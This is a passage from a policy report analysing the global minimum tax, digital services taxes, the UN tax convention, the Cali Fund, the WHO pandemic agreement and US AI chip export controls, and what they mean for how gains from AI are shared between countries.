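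This order removes most of the reward for staying outside. If the low-tax country refuses to collect, the group still pays $1.5 billion a year, but $1 billion of it goes to foreign governments instead. A country no longer has to trust its neighbours to keep their rates up, because it can collect the difference if a neighbour lowers its rate.

Low-tax countries have responded as the designers hoped. By January 2026, 46 countries and territories had a domestic top-up tax, including most of those with low or no corporate tax, according to *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Ireland expects its top-up tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

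Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) asks whether this means the tax is working or whether these places will now compete through other incentives. Both may be true. The group in the example used to save $2 billion a year by moving its profits and now saves $1 billion, so it still has a reason to move them, but a weaker one. The large country where its customers live collects no extra tax unless the group brings the profits back.

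### Digital services taxes and the stalled first part

Pillar One needed a treaty that could not, in practice, take effect without the United States, because so many of the companies it covered were American. Negotiators missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it, and President Trump suspended American participation in January 2025. According to Bruegel's analysis, the United States is unlikely ever to accept a deal that lets other countries tax its most successful companies. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that countries have since asked the OECD to plan further work.

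Some governments had already stopped waiting and introduced digital services taxes, which apply to revenue instead of profit. France, Italy and Spain charge 3% on revenue from online advertising, sales of user data and digital platforms. In 2023 they collected €668 million, €434 million and €323 million, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Side by side?* (2025). A company can't avoid such a tax by booking its profits in Bermuda, but it has to pay even when it makes a loss. A 3% charge takes a tenth of the profit of a company with a 30% profit margin, and all the profit of a company with a 3% margin.

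The United States has answered digital services taxes with trade threats. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks. In June 2026 he threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that taxes American companies this way. More than a dozen countries had such taxes by then, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). The European Union had ratified a trade deal with him the day before the threat, and it did not give way, according to Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026).

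The Supreme Court had struck down Trump's broadest tariffs in February, so he may have had trouble carrying out the threat immediately. But France, Italy and Spain together collected only about €1.4 billion from these taxes in 2023, and each exports goods worth many times that to the United States. Even a doubtful threat can therefore persuade a government that the revenue isn't worth the risk to its exports.

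### The exemption for American groups

Trump also declared in January 2025 that the minimum tax had no force in the United States. His administration objected most to the last step in the queue, which would let a country such as France tax profits that an American group had booked elsewhere. Congress then drafted section 899, nicknamed the "revenge tax", which would have heavily taxed American income flowing to countries that collected such a tax.

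On June 28, 2025, the G7 (2025), a group of seven large rich democracies, published a shared understanding that American corporate groups would be exempt from the second and third steps. Meijburg's *G7 Statement on global minimum taxes* (2025) describes the removal of section 899 from the Senate's tax bill as "crucial" to that understanding. On January 5, 2026, the wider group of 147 countries and territories accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement, which applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later.

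| Charge | Who collects it | Does an American group still owe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate tax | Country where the group books the profit | Yes |
| Domestic top-up (QDMTT) | Country where the group books the profit | Yes |
| Home-country top-up (income inclusion rule) | Country of the parent, or of a holding company lower in the group | No |
| Backstop (undertaxed profits rule) | Other countries where the group operates | No |
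| American minimum tax on foreign profits | United States | Yes, at up to 14% |
| Digital services taxes | Countries that have them | Yes |

The exemption isn't retroactive. Amgen, GE Aerospace and Mastercard were among the American companies that paid top-up taxes for 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Firms Likely to See Relief From Global Minimum Tax Dilemma* (2026).

In principle, any country can apply for the same treatment. The agreed text, in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), requires a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a minimum tax of at least 15% on domestic profits, and a tax on foreign profits. There must also be no material risk that the country's groups pay less than 15% overall, at home or abroad. Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, point out that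 these conditions closely match existing American law, and that only the United States had qualified when they wrote. Others may apply in 2027 or 2028.

The American minimum tax is easier to avoid mainly because it adds all of a group's foreign profits together. Suppose an American group books $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5% and another $10 billion in one that taxes it at 25%. It pays $3 billion on $20 billion, an average of 15%, so it owes the United States nothing more. The global rules apply to each country separately and would have added $1 billion of tax on the profit in the low-tax country. The group now avoids that charge unless the low-tax country has its own top-up tax.

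The American system is stricter in other ways. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, notes that the system gives less credit for foreign taxes, has no deduction for payroll and physical assets, and doesn't let companies carry losses forward. The group concludes that the American system may be tougher than Pillar Two overall. That may be true for a company with large foreign factories, but it is less likely for one whose main asset is software in a low-tax country.

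### What the tax raises

The OECD first expected the minimum tax to raise about $150 billion a year and later about $220 billion, according to Tax Journal's *OECD revises international tax reform revenue expectations*. Revenue so far has been lower.

| Estimate | Amount per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OECD (2024), forecast | $155–192 billion | Company data from 2017–2020, before the American exemption |
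| OECD, for the first year (2024) | $91–126 billion | Also before the exemption |
| TaxWatch, cost of the exemption | $40.5 billion | "Ball-park" figure for top-ups that American groups could escape by 2026 |

The forecast comes from *The Global Minimum Tax and the taxation of MNE profit* (Hugger, González Cabral and colleagues), which attributes about two thirds of the revenue to top-ups and one third to companies shifting less profit. *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* (Michel, 2026) cites the first-year figure and argues that the tax costs too much for what it raises. But 2024 was an incomplete test, because the backstop and the top-ups in Bermuda, Guernsey and Jersey started only in 2025.

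If the OECD's forecast and the figure in *A blank cheque?* by TaxWatch, a British campaign group, were both right, the exemption would remove between a fifth and a quarter of the revenue. TaxWatch estimates that the exemption saves the largest technology companies about $6 billion, or 11% of their tax bills outside the United States. The loss will shrink each time another low-tax country adopts a domestic top-up. Australia expects to lose only US$173 million from the exemption, out of annual government revenue of about $600 billion, according to the accounting firm Eide Bailly.

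The United States may lose revenue too, because it gives its companies credit for tax they pay abroad. A congressional committee estimated that it could lose more than $120 billion by 2033 if the rest of the world adopted the minimum tax in 2025, according to International Tax Review's *Global pillar two rollout could curb US tax revenue*. The Tax Foundation expects a net gain of $35 billion over ten years. It estimates that foreign tax credits would cost $64.3 billion, but that companies would pay $99.3 billion in tax on additional profit reported at home.

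### How much of the deal survived

The tax is arguably a partial success because most former havens now have a domestic top-up tax, which American groups still have to pay. Milin and Georges regret the exemption but argue that "a somewhat diluted minimum standard is still a minimum standard". They also think the diluted standard is better than the likely alternatives, which were a collapse of the deal or American retaliation.

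Bruegel also considers the outcome a surrender to threats. EU tax law requires unanimity, so European governments could have told Washington they couldn't change their rules. Their market was also large enough to enforce the backstop against American companies. They gave way because they feared retaliation. ZEW, a German economic research institute, had wanted the EU to suspend the tax altogether on the grounds that no other large economy applied it, although Britain and Japan do. Suspending it would have spared European companies a disadvantage but also removed much of the pressure on tax havens.

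The exemption already weakens that pressure. If a haven stopped collecting its top-up tax from American groups, no other government could now tax them under the global rules, and the American tax might not apply either. To prevent this, the agreement recognises a domestic top-up tax only if it treats all groups alike. A haven that exempted American groups would lose that recognition, and other countries could then collect top-up tax from the German and Japanese groups there. This should deter a haven with many non-American groups, but one that hosts mostly American groups might exempt them anyway. A review due by 2029 will check whether profits are moving to countries without top-up taxes and whether companies are moving their headquarters to gain the exemption.

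The United States obtained special treatment by threatening its allies, but not a complete exemption. The surviving part of the deal is the part that a low-tax country wants to enforce for its own benefit.

### Poorer countries and the talks in Nairobi

Poorer countries often attract factories with tax holidays. Under the original rules, a country could end a holiday without making a large multinational worse off, because the company would owe 15% to some government anyway. The January agreement partly reverses this by letting companies count some tax breaks as tax paid, up to 5.5% of payroll or of the yearly depreciation of physical assets, whichever is greater. Companies can instead choose a limit of 1% of the assets' value. On the payroll test, a factory in a poorer country with a payroll of $10 million could count $550,000, while a German factory with the same number of workers and a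 payroll of $60 million could count $3.3 million. Milin and Georges expect rich countries to benefit most, and according to Bruegel's analysis, poor countries may again face pressure to give tax breaks.

The stalled Pillar One would probably have done more for countries with many customers and few company headquarters. The OECD expected low- and middle-income countries to gain the most relative to the corporate tax they already collected. But the total gain was modest, at $13 billion to $36 billion a year worldwide, according to the accounting firm EY.

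Many developing countries have turned to the United Nations, where each has a vote, for a new tax convention. Its two planned protocols would cover cross-border services, including digital ones, and tax disputes. The sixth of nine negotiating sessions opened in Nairobi on November 30, 2026, and runs until December 10. The last three are due in 2027, before the text goes to the General Assembly that September, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026).

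Governments began drafting the UN tax convention line by line in August without having settled who may tax what, according to Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026). In Nairobi, Zambia proposed on behalf of the African countries that the draft require states to "adopt" measures against harmful tax practices rather than "explore" them. Mexico, Switzerland, Spain and others objected, according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a campaign group's page of live updates. Ireland, speaking for the EU, wanted no country to have to change its existing commitments unless it explicitly agreed.

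If the EU's position prevails, a country could join the UN tax convention and still keep the treaties that limit how much tax its poorer partners can collect. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. A majority of UN members can adopt a text without the United States but cannot make it sign, and it would still be free to retaliate against taxes on American companies.

### Where AI profits would be taxed

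OpenAI and Anthropic have US parent companies and serve most of their European customers through Irish subsidiaries. They have probably had little profit to tax so far because they have spent so much on computing. When larger profits arrive, which country can tax them will depend heavily on which company in the group owns the models. American law encourages companies to keep such property in the United States by taxing much of their income from foreign customers at about 14%. If an Irish subsidiary owned the models instead, Ireland could tax the profits at 15%. In either case, the customer's country could usually tax only the profits of a low-margin local sales office.

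This matters more if AI moves income from wages to profits, because wages are usually taxed where people work. The evidence for such a shift is still mixed. As an illustration, suppose employers in a country with no AI developers pay $10 billion a year for office work, and the government takes 25% of it in taxes, or $2.5 billion. AI then replaces half of the work, which saves the employers $5 billion. They pay a foreign supplier $2 billion of that for the AI and keep $3 billion as profit, which the government also taxes at 25%. The government loses $1.25 billion in taxes on wages and gains $750 million in taxes on profits, leaving it $500 million short.

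The international rules would recover little of that from the supplier, even if it were large enough for Pillar One to cover.

| What the customers' country could collect | If the supplier's profit margin is 30% | If the supplier makes no profit |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimum tax | $0 | $0 |
| Pillar One, taxed at 25% | $25 million | $0 |
| 3% digital services tax | $60 million | $60 million |

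Even the $60 million assumes a broader tax than the European ones, which cover advertising and platforms but not ordinary AI subscriptions. To close the whole gap with this tax, the government would have to set it at 25% of the supplier's revenue, and the supplier might pass much of that on to the same employers. The government could instead raise the tax on the employers' extra profits to about 42%, but they may be able to move profits abroad too.

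The shortfall would be smaller if the displaced workers found new jobs, and larger if they needed unemployment benefits. The United States, the supplier's home country, would bear none of these costs and, at a 14% tax rate, would collect $84 million on the supplier's $600 million profit. A public stake in the supplier or a payment under the Windfall Clause could send some of the remaining profit abroad, but only if its terms included people outside the United States.

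## Sharing gains from genetic data and vaccines: the Cali Fund and the pandemic agreement

The global tax deal gives poorer countries little claim on foreign companies that merely sell to them. Many of these countries have a different claim on drug and biotechnology companies, whose products often start from plants, microbes or viruses found there. Two international arrangements try to turn that claim into a share of the gains. The Cali Fund, launched in February 2025, asks companies that use genetic data to contribute money. Under the pandemic agreement, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025, countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and poorer countries would receive vaccines and medicines.

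### Why genetic data escaped the permit system

Genetic sequence data records an organism's DNA, RNA or proteins as a string of letters. A company that wanted to study a tropical microbe once had to collect it. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty, the country where the microbe lives can refuse permission or ask for a share of the profits before allowing collection. But once a researcher puts the sequence in a public database, anyone can download it without asking that country. Carbon Brief's *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* (2025) describes the fund as part of an effort to close this loophole.

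Governments could have closed it by restricting access to the databases, but scientists everywhere, including those in poor countries, rely on free access. Governments chose instead to leave the data open and ask commercial users to pay afterwards. This protects research, but it means a company already has the data when it is asked to pay.

### What a company should pay

Governments adopted the rules in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's decision *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024). The decision lists seven sectors whose companies may benefit from the data, including pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant breeding, and information services such as AI. A company should pay if it uses the data, directly or indirectly, and its three-year averages exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and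 $5 million in profit. Public universities and databases do not have to contribute.

The suggested rate is "1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue", but the decision leaves open which applies. In *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, a London School of Economics working paper, Makowska-Curran (2026) assumes that companies would pick whichever is lower. The two options compare as follows for a company with $1 billion in revenue.

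| Company's profit | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $50 million | $500,000 | $1 million | $500,000 |
| None, or a loss | $0 | $1 million | $0 |

Fast-growing AI developers would benefit from this choice. A developer with $30 billion in revenue and no profit would owe $30 million if charged on revenue and nothing if charged on profit.

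The rates apply to all of a company's profits or revenue, even if only one of its products depends on genetic data. That seems harsh on a cosmetics company that used one sequence for a single skin cream, but the alternative, tracing each product back to the data behind it, would be expensive and easy to dispute.

None of this is compulsory. Companies "should" pay, and governments can choose whether to encourage them with laws or incentives.

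### Expected billions and a first donation of $1,000

Makowska-Curran used the accounts of 21,690 eligible companies in 100 countries to estimate what the fund could raise. If all of them paid the lower rate on their 2023 results, the fund would receive $3.6 billion a year. The United States has not joined the biodiversity convention, so this figure leaves out companies based there, including most of the leading AI developers.

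Because payment is voluntary, she also simulated how many companies would take part. She estimated each company's chance of paying by multiplying three numbers, which reflect its sector's record in other voluntary schemes, how heavily the sector relies on genetic data, and whether the company is listed on a stock market. For a listed drug company, the central values are 0.50, 0.90 and 1.30, giving a 59% chance of paying. For a listed company in information services and AI, they are 0.15, 0.75 and 1.30, giving about 15%. Across 10,000 simulations, the fund raised an average of $929 million a year, half of it from drug companies.

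Receipts have been far below that. The first contribution, $1,000, arrived on November 19, 2025, nine months after the launch. It came from TierraViva AI, a British start-up too small to owe anything under the rules. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, was the first to pledge money but had paid nothing by that December. At the end of October 2026 the fund was still "nearly empty", according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

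One of Makowska-Curran's scenarios allows for a slow start, with only a tenth of the eventual contributions arriving in the first year, but that would still be about $93 million. She took her participation rates from other kinds of voluntary scheme because nobody has data on a fund like this one, and so far the rates look much too high.

Each company has a reason to free-ride, since its competitors can use the same data without paying. Paul Oldham, who runs TierraViva AI, told Carbon Brief that some companies are trying to delay. Others want the same terms for all companies, or to know what the money would pay for. Industry groups also complain of legal uncertainty and overlapping obligations under different treaties. Siva Thambisetty, a law professor at the London School of Economics, replied that these complaints would be more credible if the groups encouraged large companies to start contributing.

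A company's best reason to pay is that doing so could help resolve the complaint about overlapping obligations. Brazil, India and Malaysia have extended their benefit-sharing laws to genetic data but can do little to enforce them on public databases. A company that pays the Cali Fund receives a certificate for the year, which should free it from further claims under the fund's rules. If national authorities accepted the certificate too, one payment could replace a series of legal disputes. The certificate would be worth much more if countries could enforce their laws effectively.

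Governments could raise about $1 billion a year by persuading only the 100 largest potential contributors among the 21,690 companies. That is 27.6% of what full participation would raise, and slightly more than the total estimated under voluntary participation. Like the Windfall Clause, the fund relies on companies volunteering, and its low rate has not been enough to make them sign up.

### What the Yerevan conference decided

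The 2024 decision left the final thresholds, rates and formula for dividing the money to the next conference, COP17, held in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. There, Egypt, speaking for the African countries, argued that companies should not decide alone whether to pay, while Russia wanted payments to remain voluntary. *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports these positions from machine-generated transcripts.

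The conference president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, put off most of the difficult questions. It kept the rates as suggestions and set up a working group to report to COP18, in Quito in 2028. It also invited views on what "direct and indirect use" of genetic data means. Governments might therefore still be working out which companies the fund covers four years after creating it. Carbon Brief reported that countries signed off on all the major texts in Yerevan. An international duty to pay before 2028 looks very unlikely.

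Under the draft, the fund could start paying out before 2028 only if it had collected $150 million. Profitable companies with combined annual revenue of $150 billion could supply that in a year by paying 0.1% of their revenue, while raising it through $1,000 donations would take 150,000 of them.

### How a formula can move money

At least half of the fund should support Indigenous peoples and local communities, where national circumstances and law allow. The 2024 decision set three criteria for the countries' half: how much biodiversity a country has, how much of the genetic data came from there, and how much help it needs to build capacity. Makowska-Curran tested the effects of different combinations of these criteria.

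Dividing the money only by the origin of the data would give African countries 6.4% and a group made up mostly of rich Western countries 47.8%. The likely reason is that well-funded laboratories have sequenced the plants and animals around them, whereas much of Africa's biodiversity isn't in the databases yet. The 2024 decision notes that information on where sequences came from is often incomplete or unrepresentative.

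The formula for combining the criteria also affects each country's share, even when the official weights stay the same. Suppose a rich country and a poor country share $100 million, and each of the three criteria counts for a third. The fund can add each country's scores, or multiply them and take the cube root. Either way, it then divides the money in proportion to the results.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
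|---|---|---|
| Share of biodiversity | 30% | 70% |
| Share of genetic data | 70% | 30% |
| Share of capacity needs | 5% | 95% |
| Payment if the scores are added | $35 million | $65 million |
| Payment if the scores are multiplied | $27 million | $73 million |

Adding the scores lets the rich country's large share of genetic data make up for its low need, while multiplying them means that one very low score pulls down the whole result. In Makowska-Curran's calculations, the choice of formula and the method of putting the scores on a common scale can together move up to 13.3 percentage points of the money away from Western countries. Delegates who bargained only over the weights could miss this effect.

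These choices can greatly change how much a country gains. Canada would receive slightly more than its companies paid in if the three criteria counted equally, but it would gain more than any other country if only the origin of the data counted.

The Yerevan draft avoided the worst of this problem by leaving data origin out of its temporary formula. It would divide 20% of the countries' half equally, 10% according to income per person, and 70% according to biodiversity. If the total were $150 million, the equal part would be $15 million, or $100,000 each if 150 countries qualified. The biodiversity part would favour highly biodiverse countries, such as Brazil and Indonesia, over small poor countries with less biodiversity.

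### COVAX and the queue for vaccines

With vaccines, the difficulty was the queue for doses more than a lack of money. WHO and two international vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the whole world. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to protect about a fifth of the population in every country that took part, starting with health workers and the people most at risk.

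| Date | COVAX deliveries |
|---|---|
| February 24, 2021 | First shipment, 600,000 doses to Ghana |
| End of 2021 | Roughly 900 million doses, against a target of 2 billion |
| Mid-January 2022 | 1 billion doses |
| End of 2023, when COVAX closed | Nearly 2 billion doses, to 146 countries and territories |

Rich governments supported COVAX while making their own deals with manufacturers. By mid-November 2020, before any regulator in Europe or North America had approved a vaccine, buyers had reserved about 7.5 billion doses. Just over half were for high-income countries, which had 14% of the world's people. Some of these countries ordered enough to vaccinate their whole populations several times over, partly because nobody knew which vaccines would work. COVAX was still raising money then, so it placed its orders late.

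COVAX also depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government held back exports for months. COVAX could not use its contract with the manufacturer to make the government resume them.

Gavi estimates that COVAX still prevented about 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. But about half of its doses arrived after mid-January 2022, more than a year after rich countries began vaccinating people. No government had promised to wait its turn, and few would have kept such a promise while their own citizens were dying.

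### A share of each month's output

The pandemic agreement is meant to arrange poorer countries' access to medical supplies before the next pandemic starts. WHO describes the agreement, adopted on May 20, 2025, as legally binding, but countries can't sign it until they have agreed on an annex about pathogens. Under the agreement's main text, participating manufacturers would sign contracts giving WHO access to about 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests in a pandemic, as they produce them. At least half of that would be donated, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices.

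Suppose a manufacturer makes 50 million doses a month, and rich countries have ordered its first year of output. If WHO had to wait behind those orders, as COVAX did, it would get no doses for a year. With a 20% share of production, it would receive 10 million doses in the first month, at least 5 million of them free.

The pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex would set up a system for countries to share dangerous pathogens and their sequences quickly, and for the resulting products to reach people fairly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Governments have spent much of the negotiation on who must sign a contract, and when.

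Broadly, African countries want everyone who takes samples or data from the system to register and accept a standard contract, with some benefits due even when there is no pandemic. The European Union has preferred to keep sequence data open and to make contracts with manufacturers that choose to join. Its model is better for researchers, who often need data within hours and may have nothing to sell. But an open database recreates the Cali Fund's problem, because a company could download a sequence and make a vaccine without signing a contract.

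Even a signed contract would need a large penalty for breach. If a rich government offered $20 a dose more than WHO for those 10 million doses, the manufacturer could gain $200 million a month by selling them to that government instead. A contract also can't stop a government from blocking exports, as India did.

Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that when they met in September, they still had not agreed on how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential" or on the duties of laboratories and databases. They now aim to finish by WHO's annual assembly in May 2027. After two weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen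 über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

### What a virus sample can buy

Poorer countries have a stronger position in these talks than in the Cali Fund because they can withhold pathogen samples. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians probably couldn't have afforded. Four years later, WHO's members adopted a framework for pandemic flu. Manufacturers that use WHO's flu network now pay a total of about $28 million a year. They have also promised WHO, by contract, roughly a tenth of their vaccine output in a future flu pandemic, though no pandemic has tested that promise yet.

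So companies will pay for access when somebody controls it. That control has weakened since 2007, because a company may no longer need the physical virus to design a vaccine. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna finalized its vaccine design two days later. Laboratories still need samples to test whether vaccines and diagnostic kits work, but a country that has published the sequence has given away much of its bargaining power.

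Countries can also undercut one another. If a virus has spread to ten countries, a company needs a sample from only one of them. In late 2025 the United States, which was leaving WHO, began signing health aid deals with individual African governments and sought access to samples and outbreak data as part of the deals. A government that needs money for its clinics has good reason to accept, even if African countries could have got more by negotiating together.

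Threatening to withhold a sample is dangerous for a country, because carrying out the threat could delay a vaccine its own people need. But sharing can also hurt the country. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days.

### What states without AI companies could withhold

AI developers also depend on other countries. They have trained models on writing from around the world, and they employ people in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines to label data and check answers. To bargain the way Indonesia did, a country would need to hold something that developers can't copy or easily get elsewhere.

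Text that is already online fails this test because developers have copied it. New data is more promising, since a country with a national health service, for example, could refuse to release its medical records for training unless it received a share of the resulting products. But hospitals elsewhere have records too, and a developer could probably do without any one country's. Data in a language that few people write online is harder to replace, but withholding it would mainly lead to a model that works badly in that language.

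Countries can also refuse to let a company sell to their people. If a million people in a country would each pay $5 a month for an AI service, a ban would cost the supplier $60 million a year, or 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $30 billion. The ban would also take the service away from those people. The European Union has enough customers to make such a threat matter, and a group of African countries acting together might eventually have enough too, but Malawi alone does not.

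Physical resources may be the best thing for countries to bargain with. Data centres need land, electricity and cooling, which have to be available on site. A country with cheap hydroelectric power could ask for computing time as well as rent. But the developer can choose another site until it has built there, so the country has to get the promise in writing before construction. A few countries without leading AI developers, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, make equipment or chips that the whole industry needs, but most poor countries have nothing comparable.

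The comparison with viruses also weakens over time. Every outbreak brings a new virus, which gives the countries where it appears something new to bargain with. But a developer that already has a good model may need less from outsiders each year, particularly if AI can produce more of its own training data. Working out who is owed what would also be much harder for AI. A laboratory can usually tell where a virus sample came from, but a model learns from billions of pages, and nobody can trace most of its answers to a particular country. Dividing AI profits by the origin of the training data could repeat the 6.4% problem, because people in rich countries wrote so much of the text online.

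Perhaps the biggest difference between vaccines and AI is that rich countries have a selfish reason to share vaccines. An outbreak that continues in a poor country can produce a new variant that spreads to rich ones. Rich countries face no such direct danger when people in a poor country can't afford AI.

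## Chip export controls and unequal computing power

Most poor countries have little that AI developers can't get elsewhere, but the United States controls the advanced AI chips that nearly every developer needs. American companies design most of these chips, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted who may buy them. These export controls help determine which countries can build AI, which can run it on their own territory and which must rent it from abroad.

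### Where the computing power is

The United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures that Yam News (2026) reported. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their combined performance, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. For computing of every kind, a Chinese engineer quoted in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) puts the American share at 46% and China's at 21%.

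The largest sites are even more concentrated. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July. Their capacity equals about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, and China has three of the top 60. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, updated in August, lists 75 sites, all in North America, Europe and Asia.

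A slightly older Oxford count, which includes smaller sites, found AI data centres in 32 countries and none in more than 150, according to the NZ Herald. American and Chinese companies run over 90% of the data centres that other companies and institutions use for AI, including many abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2026) studied 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that having a data centre built locally does not guarantee a country control over it if a foreign company runs it.

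### What a country can rent

A country without AI chips can still rent them over the internet. Suppose a health ministry needs 500 chips for three months to adapt a model to a local language. At $2.50 per chip per hour, renting them would cost $2.7 million. Buying them at $30,000 each would cost $15 million, plus the cost of a building, electricity and engineers. Renting is clearly better for a project like this, and will remain so for most countries.

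Renting computing power from abroad works less well for a country that wants its own AI industry. The country usually has to pay in dollars, and its researchers tend to move to where the machines are. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* describes Nicolás Wolovick, who runs one of Argentina's most advanced AI computing centres and regularly loses his best students to the United States and Europe. A country that rents also depends on the laws of the supplier's country, which can change faster than a ministry can move its systems.

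### From three tiers to separate deals

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted the whole world into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan | Almost unlimited |
| Most other countries | Brazil, India, Poland | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with exceptions |
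| Countries under American arms embargoes, and Macau | China, Russia | Almost none |

A country in the middle group could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Data centre companies that met strict security standards could also buy more chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as giving access to those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". These terms were the closest the United States has come to a general offer of chips in return for safeguards.

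Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

Separate deals took its place. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete American AI packages, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government can help with loans and guarantees. The programme could widen access, but buyers must still pay, and they become dependent on American suppliers for every part of the package.

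In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Their governments had also promised large investments in the United States, which a country like Malawi cannot afford.

The shelved rule also left it unclear what was still illegal. Chinese companies may have used the confusion to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department said such sales had needed a licence since 2023. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped, and that data centres could keep using them. The department limited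 this continued use to "bona fide operators", a term it did not define (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### Who needs a licence since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, deals with chips that Chinese companies use without owning. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also formally ends the three-tier system.

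"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That is less than half a percent of the size of the average site in Epoch AI's July count, but it would be a large cluster for a university.

| Case | Does someone need a licence? |
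|---|---|
| A Chinese company's subsidiary buys chips in any country | Yes, as before |
| A German data centre buys chips to rent 1,000 H100s to Chinese developers | Yes |
| The German data centre already has the chips and starts renting them to Chinese developers | Yes |
| A Chinese online shop rents the chips only to recommend products | No |
| A Malaysian company buys chips for Malaysian customers | Yes |
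| An American company buys chips for Malaysian customers | No, but the seller must report it |
| A Kenyan company buys chips for Kenyan customers | No |

The rule singles out Malaysia, Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand as having a high risk of diversion. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will consider applications one by one, so the rule is not a complete ban.

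### How officials would find a breach

The government relies mainly on the companies to check one another. Chip sellers and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. A seller breaks the rule if it had "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Under American export law, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid liability by refusing to ask.

Counting chips can still be difficult. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. A Chinese developer therefore seems able to rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres without exceeding it. Training one model across them would be slow and awkward, but the developer could use them to run finished models. The exemption for product recommendations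 creates another problem, because a customer can use the same chips to train a language model at other times. Only the data centre's operator could notice the switch, and it has a financial incentive to keep the customer.

American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal sale. If a smuggler buys chips for $100 million and resells them for $150 million, the gain is $50 million and the fine could reach $300 million. The fine alone deters the smuggler only if the chance of being caught is above about 17%. Prison terms add to the deterrent where American police can make an arrest. Losing future chip supplies is a greater threat to an established data centre operator, but it doesn't deter a shell company set up for a single sale.

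### Smuggling and the effect in China

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The width of that range reflects the government's limited ability to count chips as much as the smuggling itself.

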